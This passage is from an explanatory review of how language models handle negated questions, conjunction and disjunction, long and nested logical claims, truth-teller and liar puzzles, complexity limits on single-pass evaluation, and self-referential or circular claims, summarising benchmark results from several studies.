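| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 0.570 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.5% | 44.6% | 0.526 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 0.455 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 35.1% | 35.9% | 0.095 |

The last column is a score that Hasan and colleagues designed to expose models that favour one answer. It is the lower of two accuracies, one on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and the other on questions whose correct answer is "no". A model that always gives the same answer gets 0, and one that guesses gets 0.5.

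Nine models scored above 0.5: the four in the table, Gemma 4 12B, Gemma 3 27B and 12B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. The 20 models below 0.5 were GPT-5.4-mini, the smaller Gemma and Qwen models, and every Llama, DeepSeek-R1, Aya, Mistral and Granite model tested.

The floor probably understates what the better models can do, because the answer key treats a conclusion that does not follow as if it were false. Suppose the only premise is that Ann might be at the party. This leaves open whether she will probably be there. Yet the key requires "yes" to "Is it false that it is probable that Ann will be at the party?", and a careful reader could well answer "no".

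The same problem affects "incorrect" and "not probable", but not "invalid to conclude" or "not follow", which are about the inference itself. A model that answered "no" to the three doubtful forms whenever the inference was invalid, but made no other errors, would match the key on only two-fifths of the negated questions about invalid inferences. If the forms are equally common, its floor would be (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.70, slightly above Gemma 4 31B's 0.675.

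Affirmative questions don't have this problem. On those alone, ten of the 29 models scored above 0.5 for both valid and invalid inferences. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, accepted 67.1% of the valid inferences and rejected 88.7% of the invalid ones. Most of the other 19 models were still poor at one of the two tasks, so negated questions cannot be the only source of their errors.

### "And" and "or" in the same benchmark

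If "A and B" is probable, then A and B are each probable, but the reverse does not always hold. For example, if two independent events each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that both happen is only 0.36. Hasan and colleagues tested both inferences, each in two wordings that should make no difference.

Gemma 4 31B made no errors on the affirmative versions in any of the four wordings. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the invalid inference at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it 96% of the time when the premises described two people at one event, but only 56% of the time when they described one person doing two things. Changing the wording lowered Qwen3-14B's rejection rate from 100% to 4%. If these models had applied a rule about "and", changing the scene would not have affected their answers.

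GPT-5.4-mini had the opposite problem. It rejected the invalid inference about 95% of the time but often rejected the valid one too. Given the premise that two people would probably be at a party, it accepted only 23% of the time that the first person would probably be there, compared with 66% for the second. Testing only the invalid inferences would therefore make the model appear to understand conjunction very well.

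The benchmark tests "or" with one rule, that "A or B" is probable whenever A is. Accuracy across all models and question forms was 57.4%, compared with 69.5% for the valid inference from "and". Ordinary usage may explain part of the difference. Someone who thinks Ann will attend an event would rarely say she will "attend the event or give a presentation", so the valid conclusion sounds odd.

### Why negated questions go wrong

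The errors have several possible causes. A model may ignore the negation. It may favour "yes" regardless of the question. It may take "Is it not correct that P?" as a request for agreement, like "Isn't it correct that P?", which an English speaker who accepts P would answer with "yes". These explanations predict different answers, shown here in the order "Is it correct that P?", "Is it incorrect that P?", "Is it not correct that P?".

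| How the model answers | If P is true | If P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every form literally | yes, no, no | no, yes, yes |
| Ignores the negation | yes, yes, yes | no, no, no |
| Always answers "yes" | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| Reads "not correct" as a request for agreement | yes, no, yes | no, yes, no |

The results of the two Claude models fit the last row. Sonnet 4.6 scored only 17.5% on the "not correct" and "not valid" questions, so it gave the opposite answer on 82.5% of them. A model that was merely confused by the questions should have scored about 50%. If the questions are read as requests for agreement, the opposite answers are correct, and Sonnet scores 82.5%, slightly above its 78.5% on "incorrect" and "invalid". The corresponding scores for Opus 4.7 are 79.2% and 78.1%. Both models apparently understood the content but interpreted the question differently from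 the answer key.

This explanation is incomplete. "Is it not probable that ...?" can also be a request for agreement, yet accuracy on that form was about the same as with "false" and "incorrect". For Gemma 4 31B, reversing the answer key would give 62.8%, well below its 91.5% on "incorrect" and "invalid", so it seems to have mixed the two readings. People sometimes misread negation too, but Hasan and colleagues did not test people on these questions, so we don't know how many of the "errors" an ordinary English speaker would share.

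A bias towards "yes" explains the results of some small models. Qwen3-0.6B, which answered YES to every question in Villuri and colleagues' experiment, accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences in affirmative form and rejected only 3.0% of the invalid ones. DeepSeek-R1 32B answered "yes" to 98.3% of the questions both when they used "incorrect" or "invalid" and when they used "not correct" or "not valid". But a preference for "yes" doesn't explain every model's results, because Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini leaned towards "no". Among the Qwen 3 models, the bias generally shrank as model size increased, though not at every step.

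Most evidence that models ignore negation comes from earlier systems. According to Hasan and colleagues' summary, *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT were often insensitive to negation. Larger models were no better, and sometimes worse, unless they had been trained to follow instructions. *Which bird does not have wings* (2026) cites the same work as finding that models tend to answer negated statements as if they were affirmative. The Claude models correctly answered most questions containing the word "incorrect", so ignoring negation cannot explain their results.

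Missing knowledge is the easiest explanation to rule out in the probability benchmark, because each prompt contains everything needed for the answer. In fact-checking, though, it can contribute to inconsistency. A model that does not know whether P is true and guesses separately each time will give the same answer to P and "not P" in half of all cases. If it also has a bias towards "yes" and gives that answer whenever it is unsure, it will contradict itself every time.

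Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, suggest a deeper cause. A language model assigns probabilities to strings of words, and the probabilities of all strings of a given length must sum to 1. If any other string has a nonzero probability, the probabilities of the strings "A" and "not A" sum to less than 1. But the probabilities that A is true and that A is false must sum to exactly 1. Asher and Bhar conclude that models which draw their statements from such a distribution are bound to make logical errors.

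The calculation is correct, but it applies less to the tests in this section. The probability that a model will write "Paris is in France" is not the probability it gives to the claim, since it could write many other things instead. When a question allows only "yes" or "no", the relevant probabilities are those of the two answers. The argument doesn't rule out a model that gives "yes" a probability of 90% when asked about A and 10% when asked about "not A".

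Asher and Bhar's remedy, which does not depend on the argument, treats "not" as an operation on the model's output. If the model gives A a probability of 0.7, their method assigns 0.3 to "not A" without asking the model about it separately. This makes the two probabilities consistent by design. They report large accuracy gains for models such as Llama-3-8B on tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

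Errors with "not" can have serious consequences when the negated claim is an instruction. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation. Models trained on documents that deny a claim can also learn the opposite of what the documents say. Some probes fail on negated claims too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found this for one of five topics in Mistral-7B.

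### Thinking before answering

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested whether this helps. In April 2026, they gave five models 350 sets of questions, each made up of a base question and four reformulations. One reformulation in each set added a single negation, so that "Is the ground wet?" became "Is the ground not wet?". They ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini both without reasoning and with high reasoning effort.

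Gu and Chen counted a set as consistent only if all five answers were correct, so their score measures accuracy as well as consistency. The table's middle column gives a separate consistency score for the single negation. Their appendix defines this score as the share of sets in which the model answered both the base question and its negation correctly. That share can't exceed the model's accuracy on the base question, but o4-mini's 99.1% does, so the published figures must follow a different rule.

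| Model | Base question correct | Consistency score for single negation | All five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 98.9% | 94.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 94.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 98.9% | 98.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 92.3% | 86.6% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 99.1% | 96.9% |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4-mini considerably. Much of the gain was in rewriting "if P then Q" as "if not Q then not P", where its score rose from 72.4% to 94.5%. It did not improve on single negations, but it had made few mistakes on them without reasoning.

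Reasoning seems to have made single negations harder for GPT-5.4, but most of the drop comes from questions about "all" and "some". On the 50 sets in that category, the model with reasoning often answered "Cannot be determined", including on 26 of the 50 single negations. The answer key always counted this answer as wrong. On the other 300 sets, the model got all five answers right in 97.7% of sets with reasoning and 85.7% without it. Only seven of those 300 sets contained any error with reasoning, so at least 20 of the model's 27 errors on single negations, where it scored 92.3%, came from the questions about "all" and "some".

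Some of the hesitant answers about "all" and "some" may not be mistakes. In modern logic, "some F is G" does not follow from "every F is G", because there may be no Fs. Gu and Chen describe the problem as excessive caution about valid inferences, and they checked the answer key by hand. But if some of their questions depend on this inference, a model that thinks longer may be applying a stricter standard than the key.

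The models had almost no difficulty with "and" and "or" in this test. Fifty sets used De Morgan's laws, under which "not both P and Q" means the same as "not P or not Q". GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% for consistency on these reformulations, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96%. The two GPT models scored 100% even without reasoning.

Telling a model to think step by step had little effect. It raised GPT-5.4-mini's share of fully correct sets from 60.3% to 61.7% and left GPT-5.4's unchanged. OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained specifically for reasoning, had the highest share in the test even though it is small and dates from 2025.

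## What happens when claims grow longer or are nested inside one another?

Most questions in those tests were short, often a simple question with a single "not" added. To study the effect of length alone, researchers need claims they can extend as far as they like without adding new facts.

Ibragimov, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2025), in *On the logical skills of large language models*, generated such claims from set theory, the mathematics of collections. Each claim states that certain sets exist and that some of them are elements of others, as in these two examples:

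- There are sets A, B and C such that A is an element of B and B is an element of C.
- There are sets A, B and C such that A is an element of B, B is an element of C, and C is an element of A.

The first claim is true because A can be the empty set, B the set whose only element is A, and C the set whose only element is B. The second is false because an axiom of standard set theory forbids sets from being elements of one another in a circle. Ibragimov and colleagues proved that only such circles can make a claim of this kind false. A computer can therefore generate claims of any length together with their truth values, and a model needs only basic notation and set theory to judge them. Although a false claim describes a circle of sets, it does not mention truth or refer to itself.

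Ibragimov and colleagues varied five things: the number of sets, the number of conjuncts (the parts joined by "and"), the kinds of relation between the sets, the number of negations, and the length of the shortest circle in a false claim. Increasing one of them does not always make a claim harder. For example, two conjuncts mention at most four sets, so if a claim has two conjuncts and 15 sets, at least 11 of the sets are never mentioned. Similarly, a claim that contains "A is an element of A" is easy to recognize as false, however long it is.

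### Accuracy by number of conjuncts

The main test had 5,088 claims, each with 3 to 15 sets and 2 to 10 conjuncts. Half were true, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" without writing out any reasoning. The table shows six of the 26 models, with each score averaged over the different numbers of sets.

| Model | 2 conjuncts | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
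|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (September 2024) | 100.0% | 97.6% | 89.1% | 83.7% | 78.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 100.0% | 87.8% | 84.0% | 82.2% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100.0% | 97.0% | 90.6% | 81.4% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 99.5% | 91.5% | 80.6% | 73.7% | 70.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.9% | 91.8% | 74.1% | 62.7% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

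The first five models could do the task, since they made almost no mistakes on claims with two conjuncts. Their accuracy fell as the claims grew longer, although the longer claims required no new knowledge.

Changing the form of a claim lowered scores more than making it longer. In a second test, Ibragimov and colleagues wrote the same kind of claim with a negation in front. "There are sets A, B and C such that A is an element of B and B is an element of C" becomes "It is not the case that, for all sets A, B and C, A is not an element of B or B is not an element of C." With two conjuncts, Llama 3.1 405B fell from 100% to 51.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 50.3%. The best of the 26 models, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 62.5%. The first five models in the table all did better on ten conjuncts in the plain form than on two in the negated form.

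Ibragimov and colleagues counted this as one negation, but the rewriting also turns "some" into "every", "and" into "or", and each "is an element of" into "is not an element of". To undo it, a reader must apply De Morgan's laws and the matching rule for quantifiers. GPT-5.4 made no errors on De Morgan reformulations in Gu and Chen's test of April 2026, even without reasoning, so the failure may not carry over to newer models. However, Gu and Chen's sentences were in English, and notation can matter a lot. When Ibragimov and colleagues added subset relations to the claims, Claude 3 Haiku scored 58.2% on claims with two conjuncts written in logical symbols and 94.2% when they wrote the claims in words.

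Written reasoning helped most models. On a mixed set of 756 claims, asking them to reason step by step raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 78.7% to 96.3% and GPT-4o's from 80.6% to 88.8%, though Llama 3.1 405B stayed at 83%. The researchers then built a harder set of 200 claims, with 6 to 12 sets, up to 14 conjuncts and up to four negations. Refuting a false claim in this set took at least three conjuncts. GPT-4o scored only 53.5% on it with step-by-step reasoning, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74.0%. Models trained for reasoning did far better. DeepSeek-R1 reached 95.5%, and two OpenAI models improved sharply at higher reasoning effort.

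| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 56.5% | 90.0% | 96.5% |
| o1 (December 2024) | 86.5% | 95.5% | 98.5% |

At high effort, o1 missed only three of the 200 claims. By early 2025, the decline in accuracy on longer claims mainly affected models that answered immediately or had no special training in reasoning.

### Learning the rules or the test

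A high score on generated claims doesn't show that a model has learned the logical rules. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann, 2022) studied this by training transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to decide whether sets of English sentences were consistent. The training data had 60,000 sets of 15 to 30 sentences each.

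They also varied the grammar. The simplest sentences had forms such as "Every artist is a beekeeper", and richer ones added verbs and phrases such as "who is not a dentist". Even a few such sentences can require careful thought. For example, if some artist hates no beekeeper and every beekeeper hates some artist, then some artist is not a beekeeper. If every artist were a beekeeper, the artist who hates no beekeeper would be one too, and would therefore hate some artist. That artist would also be a beekeeper, which is a contradiction.

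The trained networks did surprisingly well on new sets of sentences, but further analysis suggested that they had adapted to the settings of the program that generated the data rather than learned the underlying logic. The networks were specially trained and date from 2022, so the result doesn't transfer directly to today's general models. The same risk applies to any test whose items come from a generator, because the training data may contain similar items.

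Models can also solve a task in ways its designers did not intend. BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 tasks from 2022, includes formulas built from "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not". One example, quoted in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), is "not ( ( not not True ) )", which is false. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues tried to make the task harder by lengthening the formulas, but their test model remained highly accurate however many clauses they added, by treating each formula as a line of Python code.

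They blocked this route by replacing some of the symbols with sentences of the same truth value, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" for "True". The model then had to judge whether each sentence was true as well as combine the truth values. On the new task GPT-4o scored 22.5%, little better than the 20% expected from guessing, while o3-mini at high effort scored 67.0%. A wrong answer on this task can come from missing knowledge as well as from faulty logic.

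### Web of Lies

Truth predicates can also make a claim longer. In Web of Lies, each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and each comments on another. "Ben says Ana lies" is a claim about the truth of Ana's claims, and a comment on Ben adds another level. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley et al., 2024) describes the original task as a chain of functions, each of which keeps or reverses a truth value.

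Ana tells the truth. Ben says Ana lies. Cleo says Ben lies. Dov says Cleo tells the truth. Eva says Dov lies. Does Eva tell the truth?

| Person | Statement | Is the statement true? | So the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (given) | | tells the truth |
| Ben | Ana lies | no | lies |
| Cleo | Ben lies | yes | tells the truth |
| Dov | Cleo tells the truth | yes | tells the truth |
| Eva | Dov lies | no | lies |

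The answer is no. A shortcut is to count how many times "lies" occurs, because each "lies" reverses the truth value and each "tells the truth" keeps it. Here "lies" occurs three times after a truthful start, so Eva is a liar. The order of the sentences does not matter as long as they all belong to the chain.

White and colleagues report that language models scored close to 100% on the original task by October 2022. Their harder version adds up to 19 irrelevant sentences, such as comments about unrelated people. Counting every "lies" no longer works, because the model must identify which sentences belong to the chain. The harder version also refers to some people by their location, so the model must match "the person at the museum" with a name.

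Each question in the new version asks about three people, which lowers scores even if a model reasons equally well about each person. A model that is right about each one 80% of the time, independently, gets all three right only 51% of the time, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Even so, the task was a weakness for ten of the 40 models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. All ten scored lower on it, relative to their overall performance, than on any other task.

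BIG-Bench Extra Hard combines this version with a new one in which some people's honesty remains unknown. We can still draw some conclusions in such cases. Suppose Hana says that Ivo lies, and we know nothing else about either. Either Hana is truthful and Ivo lies, or Hana lies and Ivo is truthful, so anyone who says that exactly one of them is truthful must be telling the truth. Working up the chain one person at a time would not show this, because we don't know whether the first person is truthful.

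In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 14.5% on this task, DeepSeek-R1 29.5% and o3-mini at high effort 43.0%, compared with 5.5% for guessing. Kazemi and colleagues had made each task in the benchmark harder until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. The low scores therefore show that it was possible to build puzzles of this kind that models of the time usually got wrong, but not how often such models misjudge ordinary claims about other claims.

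A later result suggests that a model's accuracy depends on how it solves the problem. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) describes an automated way to improve a model's instructions. When the instructions only defined truth-tellers and liars, the model scored 52% on the Extra Hard task and tended to lose track in long chains. Instructions to write each statement as an equation, with one sign for "same" and another for "different", raised the score to 67%. The automated process eventually produced the advice to find one person whose honesty is certain and work outward from there, much like the solution in the table above. But there may be no such person when people's comments lead back to themselves, as in many knights-and-knaves puzzles.

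### How small errors add up

Long chains are difficult even for a model that is good at each step. Suppose a model misreads each step of a chain with probability e, independently of the other steps, and that each misreading reverses the truth value the model carries forward.

Let pₙ be the probability that the value is correct after n steps. It is correct in two cases. Either it was correct before and the model read the step correctly, or it was wrong before and the model misread the step, so that the two errors cancelled. Therefore

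pₙ = pₙ₋₁(1 − e) + (1 − pₙ₋₁)e.

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives

pₙ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(pₙ₋₁ − ½).

Each step thus multiplies the model's advantage over guessing by 1 − 2e. If the model starts from a correct value, its initial advantage is ½, and after n steps

pₙ = (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2.

The table gives the results for two error rates. The third column is the probability, (1 − e)ⁿ, that the model read every step correctly.

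| Steps | Right answer, e = 2% | Every step right, e = 2% | Right answer, e = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 72% | 67% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 56% | 36% | 95.2% |

A model that reads 98% of single steps correctly is therefore barely better than chance after 50 steps. At an error rate of 2%, accuracy falls to 75% after about 17 steps, while at 0.1% it takes about 346 steps. A model that is only slightly more accurate on short claims may therefore handle claims many times longer.

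The final answer also makes the reasoning look better than it was. At 50 steps and an error rate of 2%, the model gets the right answer 56% of the time but reads every step correctly only 36% of the time. In about 20% of cases, it gets the right answer by luck because it makes an even number of mistakes, which cancel out. A researcher who wants to know whether a model followed the chain should therefore check the intermediate values too.

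A mistake about one part of a long conjunction often doesn't change the answer, but in Web of Lies a mistake at any step reverses it unless another mistake cancels it out. A model with the same error rate per step can therefore be much more accurate on one claim than on another of the same length.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If a model instead always treats "lies" as "tells the truth", it will be right only when "lies" occurs an even number of times. This happens in half of all random chains of any length, so the model's accuracy would be 50% from the first step instead of declining gradually. Real models may also correct some of their mistakes, which would slow the decline. The formula is therefore a baseline for interpreting results, and researchers can test it by plotting accuracy against chain length.

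### What a single pass cannot do

Results from computational complexity theory, which studies the resources that problems require, suggest that even a perfect model could not judge arbitrarily long claims immediately. The error formula does not imply this limit.

A transformer processes its input in a fixed number of layers, each of which works on all the words at once. A model that must answer "true" or "false" without writing anything first therefore has the same number of consecutive steps to evaluate a long claim as a short one.

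Nested formulas seem to need more steps as they grow. Consider a formula that joins 1,024 atomic claims in pairs, then joins the pairs, and so on. Evaluating it from the bottom up takes ten rounds, because each round halves the number of values left, and doubling the length of the formula adds another round. This doesn't rule out a faster method, but theorists have related the question of whether one exists to two well-studied classes of problems.

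Each class is the set of problems that one kind of circuit can solve. A circuit is a network of simple gates that each compute one bit. TC0 circuits have a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Their gates can take many inputs and determine whether most of them are 1, and the number of gates can grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length. NC1 circuits have gates with at most two inputs, but the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in the example with 1,024 claims. NC1 contains every problem in TC0. Most theorists expect it to contain more, but nobody has proved this.

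Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating an arbitrary formula built with "and", "or" and "not" is complete for NC1, which means that the problem is in NC1 and that a simple translation turns any other NC1 problem into it. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only TC0 problems in one pass, if the precision of its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. If such a transformer could evaluate every formula in one pass, every NC1 problem would be in TC0 and the two classes would be equal. So unless the two classes are equal, every such model gets some formulas wrong when it has to answer immediately.

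The limit applies only to some kinds of nesting. To judge a stack of truth predicates on an atomic claim, a reader only needs to know whether the atomic claim is true and whether "is false" occurs an odd or even number of times. TC0 circuits can count, so the theory does not rule out a transformer judging such stacks in one pass, at any truth level. The same holds for a Web of Lies chain without irrelevant sentences. When there are irrelevant sentences in random order, the model has to follow the links from person to person. For unlimited numbers of people, this problem is complete for a class that contains NC1, so the limit applies again.

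The result also doesn't apply to short formulas. For any maximum length, some network with enough layers handles every formula up to that length. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, while a formula that joins a million atomic claims in pairs is only 20 levels deep. One layer of a network needn't correspond to one level of a formula, but the comparison shows that the limit can't explain mistakes about a single "not" or why Llama 3.1 405B scored only 72.7% on ten conjuncts. Those errors have more to do with what the model learned than with what a network of its size could compute.

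Written reasoning removes the fixed limit on consecutive steps. Each word a model writes becomes part of its input for the next pass, so the model can work out one part of a formula, write down the value and use it later. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) analysed how much this helps. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, transformers can solve some problems that are complete for NC1. If it can grow as any polynomial of the length, they can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which include evaluating formulas of any depth.

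These theorems show that suitable networks exist, not that training will produce them. o1 and o3-mini improved at higher reasoning effort, which fits the theory, but the test claims had at most 14 conjuncts, so the improvement may have another explanation, such as longer reasoning giving a model more chances to notice a mistake. Errors can also add up when a model writes out its steps, so working through a chain of 50 statements still requires a very low error rate per step or some way of checking the result. In Web of Lies, for example, the model could follow the chain and then count the reversals separately.

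### Claims nested in belief and knowledge

People also nest claims by reporting what someone knows or believes. "James knows that Mary knows that Paris is in France" has two such layers. The rules for these layers differ from those for truth predicates, as the next table shows for a claim P.

| Claim | Does P follow from it? | Does it follow from P? |
|---|---|---|
| "P" is true | yes | yes |
| Mary knows that P | yes | no |
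| Mary believes that P | no | no |

Truth predicates can be removed or added freely. "Knows" can be removed but not added, because people can't know something false but often don't know things that are true. "Believes" can be neither removed nor added. A reader can work out what a nested claim implies about the world by removing each "knows" from the outside in, stopping at the first "believes". "James knows that Mary believes that P" implies that Mary believes P, but not that P is true. "James believes that Mary knows that P" implies nothing about Mary or P.

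Suzgun and colleagues tested models on such claims with a benchmark called KaBLE, first in the preprint *Belief in the Machine* (2024) and then in a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025). The later study asked 24 models 13,000 questions across 13 tasks, each built around both true and false claims. Three tasks concern recursive knowledge, as in "James knows that Mary knows that P".

Recent models did well on recursive knowledge, but Suzgun and colleagues found that the models' reasoning was inconsistent from one question to the next. They concluded that most models lacked a firm understanding of the rule that knowledge requires truth. Results are hard to interpret, though, for items where the core claim, P, is false. In that case, "James knows that Mary knows that P" cannot be true. A model that accepts this premise has to accept P, while a model that checks P against the facts has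 to reject the premise. Both responses are consistent, so accuracy on these items depends partly on which one the answer key counts as correct.

The largest failures involved only one layer of nesting. When a user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it, the answer is yes whether or not the belief is true. GPT-4o got this right 98.2% of the time for true beliefs but 64.4% for false ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Across the newer models in the study, accuracy on false beliefs was 62.6% when the belief was the user's and 95% when it was a third person's.

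"I believe that P" and "Mary believes that P" have the same logical structure, so nesting cannot explain why models handle them differently. More likely, models treat a user's false belief as a mistake to correct, and answer whether P is true instead of whether the user believes it. They would then be misreading what the user wants, much as the Claude models apparently do when they take "Is it not correct that ...?" as a request for agreement. This is still an error, since a doctor or lawyer may need an accurate record of what someone believes, but it is weak evidence that models cannot track nested claims.

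*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) examines the explanation that models fail because they are checking facts. KaBLE expresses beliefs only with the verb "believe", so the newer study uses 18 verbs. It also compares instructions that require, permit or forbid the model to check the underlying claim. If the explanation is right, forbidding the check should bring accuracy on false beliefs closer to accuracy on true ones. As the title indicates, performance depends on the wording, which a purely logical difficulty with belief would not explain.

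## What do models make of claims that refer to themselves or to each other in a circle?

Removing truth predicates from a claim one at a time usually leads to a plain fact. When claims refer to themselves or to each other in a circle, this process can go on forever. That alone doesn't make the claims contradictory, because some circles have exactly one consistent assignment of truth values.

The liar sentence, "This claim is false", has no consistent truth value. If it is true, the T-schema implies that it is false. If it is false, then what it says holds, so it is true. The truth-teller, "This claim is true", can be called either true or false without contradiction, and no fact decides between the two.

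Two claims can create a paradox together even if neither refers directly to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) gives an example in which Max claims that what Agnes says is true, and Agnes claims that what Max says is not true. If Max is right, so is Agnes, which makes Max wrong. If Max is wrong, so is Agnes, which makes Max right. If Agnes instead claimed that what Max says is true, they could both be right or both be wrong.

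A ring of claims in which each claim only calls the next one true or false never has exactly one solution. If an odd number of the claims use "false", going once around the ring reverses the starting value, so there is no solution. If the number is even, the value comes back unchanged, so both starting values work.

With "and" or "or", a single solution becomes possible, as in this example from *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026):

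- A: B is true.
- B: C is false.
- C: A is false and B is true.

A is true exactly when B is. C requires A to be false and B to be true, so C is false. B is therefore true, and so is A.

Checking all eight combinations of truth values for the three claims gives the same result. For each combination, the table shows the values the claims would then have. A combination is a solution if the resulting values are the same as the starting ones.

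| Assumed values of A, B, C | Resulting values of A, B, C | Solution? |
|---|---|---|
| true, true, true | true, false, false | no |
| true, true, false | true, true, false | yes |
| true, false, true | false, false, false | no |
| true, false, false | false, true, false | no |
| false, true, true | true, false, true | no |
| false, true, false | true, true, true | no |
| false, false, true | false, false, false | no |
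| false, false, false | false, true, false | no |

Guessing and revising does not work here because every wrong guess ends up in the same loop. The loop goes from all three claims being true to true, false, false, then to false, true, false, and then back to all three being true.

### Working up from "unknown"

Kripke defined grounded claims precisely with a construction that starts by marking every claim as unknown. In each round, a reader re-evaluates every claim using the previous round's values. The negation of an unknown claim is unknown. A conjunction with one false part is false, and a disjunction with one true part is true, even if the other part is unknown. For a finite set of claims, the process soon reaches a round that changes nothing. The claims marked true or false by then are grounded.

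Some circular claims get a truth value in this way. In Kripke's Watergate example, Dean's one true remark settles Nixon's claim, and Nixon's claim then settles Dean's claim in the next round.

A depends on B, B depends on C, and C depends on both A and B, so the construction leaves all three unknown after the first round and stops. The liar and the truth-teller also stay unknown, and only the search distinguishes these cases.

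| Claims | Kripke's construction | Solutions found by search |
|---|---|---|
| This claim is false. | unknown | 0 |
| This claim is true. | unknown | 2 |
| A, B and C above | unknown | 1 |
| This claim is true or Paris is in France. | true | 1 |

The search becomes more expensive as claims are added, because each new claim doubles the number of combinations. Six claims already have 64.

Whether A is true depends on one's theory of truth. Kripke's basic construction leaves it without a truth value, while someone who allows only "true" and "false" has to call it true. An experimenter grading the answer therefore has to tell the model which theory to use.

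### Contradictions that aren't there

Bae tested whether models mistake circles with one solution for contradictions. Bae told the model to use only the values true and false and to consider every combination. After brief reasoning, the model had to label one claim TRUE, FALSE, UNDERDETERMINED if the claim was true in some solutions and false in others, or INCONSISTENT if there was no solution.

The main analysis used 56 circular systems of four to six claims, each with exactly one solution. Answering INCONSISTENT was therefore always wrong, and Bae called this error a phantom paradox. The four models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-11B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-VL-8B, all open models from 2024 or 2025.

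Each system had a grounded version that had the same solution but used constants in place of the references that closed the circle. In the example above, C could become "(the constant FALSE) and (the constant TRUE)", while A and B stayed the same. A reader could then work out C, then B, then A.

Each system also had a constraint twin, which expressed the same conditions as rules about bits. For example, "A: B is true" would become two rules: at least one of "bit A equals 0" and "bit B equals 1" must hold, and at least one of "bit A equals 1" and "bit B equals 0" must hold.

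The table shows how often each model wrongly answered INCONSISTENT.

| Model | Circular systems | Grounded twins | Constraint twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.6% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55.4% | 43.8% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.8% | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12.5% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Average | 45.3% | 14.3% | 8.9% |

On average, the models made this error 31.0 percentage points more often on circular systems than on their grounded twins. The gap was 57.1 points for Gemma and 43.8 for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 11.6 for each of the other two models. Llama-3.2-11B often called even the grounded twins inconsistent, and its gap could be due to chance.

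An answer of INCONSISTENT was only weak evidence that a circular system had no solution. The models correctly gave this answer for 64% of the systems with no solution, but they also wrongly gave it for 43% of the systems with at least one. A test containing only real paradoxes would miss those wrong answers, so Bae recommends that tests of paradoxes also include solvable circles and grounded twins.

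Individual answers were unstable. Bae ran the prompts in batches, which can slightly change the rounding of numbers inside a model. This can change one word of the reasoning and eventually the answer. When Bae ran a subset of the items one at a time, only 175 of 256 labels stayed the same. The overall effect held, with a gap between circular systems and grounded twins of 30.5 points on this subset, compared with 27.3 in batches.

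After a small pilot suggested the effect, Bae fixed the main hypothesis and analysis before collecting the answers. Still, the result comes from one author and one prompt format, and the study tested no frontier or reasoning-specialized models. Qwen was the most accurate of the four models and made the error least often, so stronger models may make it rarely or not at all.

### Difficulty, wording and circularity

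Circular systems were also harder than their grounded twins, so models had more opportunities to make errors of any kind.

| Model | Correct on circular systems | Correct on grounded twins | Correct on constraint twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.0% | 70.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 16.1% | 37.5% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 30.4% | 83.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.3% | 98.2% | 30.4% |
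| Average | 31.9% | 72.3% | 17.9% |

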